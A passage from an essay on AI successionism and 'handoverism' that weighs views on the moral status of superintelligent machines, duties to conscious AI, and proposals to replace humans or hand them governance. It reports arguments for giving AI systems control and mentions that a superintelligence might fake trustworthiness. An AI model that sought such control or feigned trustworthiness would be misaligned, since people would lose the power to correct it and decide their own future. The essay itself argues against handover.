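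A third group, including Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, thinks the capacity to feel is what matters. They count equal amounts of suffering equally, whether a professor or a pig is suffering. On this view, a mind that feels nothing has no interests to consider, however intelligent it is, but a superintelligence that felt a million times more intensely than we do could have far stronger moral claims than ours. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. The monster's claims would come from its feelings rather than its intelligence, though, and people who score higher on intelligence tests don't seem to be happier.

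| View of moral status | A superintelligence that feels | A superintelligence that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Status comes in degrees | Counts for more than a person, perhaps vastly more | Depends on whether thinking and planning are enough without feeling |
| All persons count equally | Counts for as much as one person | Counts for as much as one person, if reasoning is enough to be a person |
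| The capacity to feel matters | Its feelings count as much as equally strong feelings in anyone else | Doesn't count |

None of these views implies that superintelligences should replace us. Moral status affects how we should treat beings that exist, but it doesn't oblige us to create beings with the highest status. Kagan ranks people above dogs, but it doesn't follow that we should replace dogs with people.

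### What would we owe to the minds we make?

If AI systems were conscious, their makers would have duties to them. Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that giving these systems aims that suit us would then not be enough. Kant held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means, so the makers would also have to ensure that the systems could flourish.

Klotz draws on the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think the duties of an AI system's makers would resemble those of parents. Parents bring children into existence without their consent and are responsible for the conditions the children live in. The makers would also decide how the system's mind works, which would give them more control than any parent has and arguably more responsibility. Good parents want their children to have good lives, not just to be useful or obedient.

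He also worries that if general intelligence tends to endanger any species that has it, making a new intelligent species may harm its members. That doesn't seem to follow. People born in 1950 grew up under the threat of nuclear war, and few of them wish they had never existed. The possibility of suffering is a better reason for caution. Klotz cites the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines, because developers could create suffering on a huge scale without knowing it.

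The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a simpler solution, which is to avoid building machines we would have duties to. Klotz doesn't disagree, but points out that companies may build them anyway.

These duties would rule out treating conscious machines as mere tools. They wouldn't require us to disappear, since parents owe their children food, affection and an education but don't have to die early so that their children can inherit. We also can't wrong a machine by deciding never to build it.

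### The people who are already here

A successionist might say that we should judge a world by the total good it contains. On this view, if a world of machines would contain twice as much happiness, knowledge and beauty as a world of people, we should prefer the world of machines.

If machines replaced us, the people who lost their lives or their future would have a complaint, and the machines' happiness wouldn't compensate them. In the same way, a manager who replaces a gloomy workforce with a cheerful one raises the average mood in the office without making any of the original workers happier. On Korsgaard's view that everything good must be good for someone, we can't add the machines' gains and our losses into a single total. People who do believe in such totals usually accept that killing someone is wrong, even if the killer plans to have a child who would be unusually happy.

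This objection is strongest against a violent or sudden replacement. It has less force if people are free to live out their lives and have fewer children over several centuries. People who wanted grandchildren might still object to a society that had made it harder to have children, but no one's life would have been cut short.

Nearly everyone would also want a say in what happens to them. Torres quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved in building AI, he would want to know why the people building it got to decide what happened to him.

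### Favouring what we love

People may also prefer a human future without proving that it would contain the most value. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways apes could give way to something cleverer. In one, they gradually evolve into us. In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay favours a future in which our actual descendants spread more slowly to other planets, even if it contains less value by some objective measure. It makes an exception for near-certain human extinction, when it would be worth trying to leave a good successor behind.

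The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general reason for this kind of attachment. He argued that we have some reason to keep an existing valuable thing, even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Parents who love their daughter wouldn't exchange her for a cleverer and kinder girl, even if they don't think she is the best child in the world.

Critics can fairly reply that racists also favour their own kind, and that the history of ethics is partly one of learning to care about outsiders. But giving more to those we love is different from denying others what we owe them. A father may spend his savings on his own child's education, but he mustn't steal from the child next door. Similarly, people may decline to make way for machines, but they may not torture machines that can feel.

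It is also hard to say which successors count as ours. Humans living 10,000 years from now may share so few of our values that someone today could feel just as close to a civilisation of machines. That feeling isn't a mistake, but it doesn't entitle her to choose successors for everyone else.

Another argument against replacement uses the analogy of improving a forest. Suppose we tell an enthusiast that we like the forest because it is green and full of birdsong, and he offers to replace it with plastic trees and singing drones that are greener and louder. The replacement would have the properties we listed, but it wouldn't be a forest. The example shows how easily we can leave out something important when we describe what we value, and a list of the traits of a worthy successor could have the same gap. It doesn't show that nothing could be better than what we have, since someone could improve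 a real forest by bringing back the giant trees that loggers removed or by getting rid of the mosquitoes.

### A strict immigration policy for machines

James Hughes, an American sociologist, has long supported radical human enhancement, and was one of the four people Agar argued against in *Humanity's End*. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, still rejects Agar's case against enhanced humans but thinks it works well against superintelligent machines. (Agar has partly retracted it himself. In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement* (2025), he allows that people who settle in space may need radical enhancement to survive.)

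Agar feared beings with interests separate from ours and power we couldn't understand. Even if they meant well, we would live under their rule. Hughes doesn't expect this from gradual enhancement. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy to slow her ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Superintelligent machines would have no such ties, and even the companies building them don't fully understand them.

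Hughes therefore recommends a "conservative immigration policy for machines". A democratic state would decide whether to allow machines with wills of their own, examine their values and behaviour, and give them more legal rights as they earned trust. He has argued for decades that rights should depend on sentience and consciousness, not species, and he doesn't rule out machine citizens. But he thinks welcoming new members into the moral community doesn't require letting them kill or dominate the existing ones.

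His policy suits machines that arrive slowly and are about as capable as we are. It would be much harder to apply to a superintelligence, which might know how to appear trustworthy and which officials would have little power to deport. Hughes's argument also counts against Kurzweil more than Hughes acknowledges. Hughes wants members of the community to live together in rough equality, but a person whose intelligence had doubled every four months until it was a million times greater would no longer be even roughly equal to anyone else.

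### Handing over the decisions

By late 2026, the main argument had shifted from replacing people to governing them. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that we should hand over to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It argues that such systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, much smarter and better at making decisions, and better able to cope with the hard choices that would come quickly if AI began improving itself. Teslo quotes a similar suggestion from Scott Alexander. Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction, and he asks why we shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

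The first reason matters most, because intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Developers might train a machine to be more virtuous than most people, but we would have to be sure of its virtue before giving it full control, since it could then prevent us from changing our minds. Teslo doubts that anyone could be sure enough, and asks what democracy would mean if people no longer chose the world's direction.

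A ruler can also be wise and kind and still deprive its subjects of control over their own lives. Adults generally want that control, even when a cleverer relative would make better decisions for them. Giving it up would be a real loss, though some people would accept it in exchange for an end to war and disease.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that handing over to AI successors is extremely unpopular with the public, but cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support it. Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic supported it. Williams thinks that Amodei's earlier writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest otherwise.

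Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes handover, but thinks the AI companies have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. He considers every alternative that he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, either worse or so unstable that it would collapse. If he is right, people who want to keep deciding their own future have a reason to oppose building it, however kind it might be.
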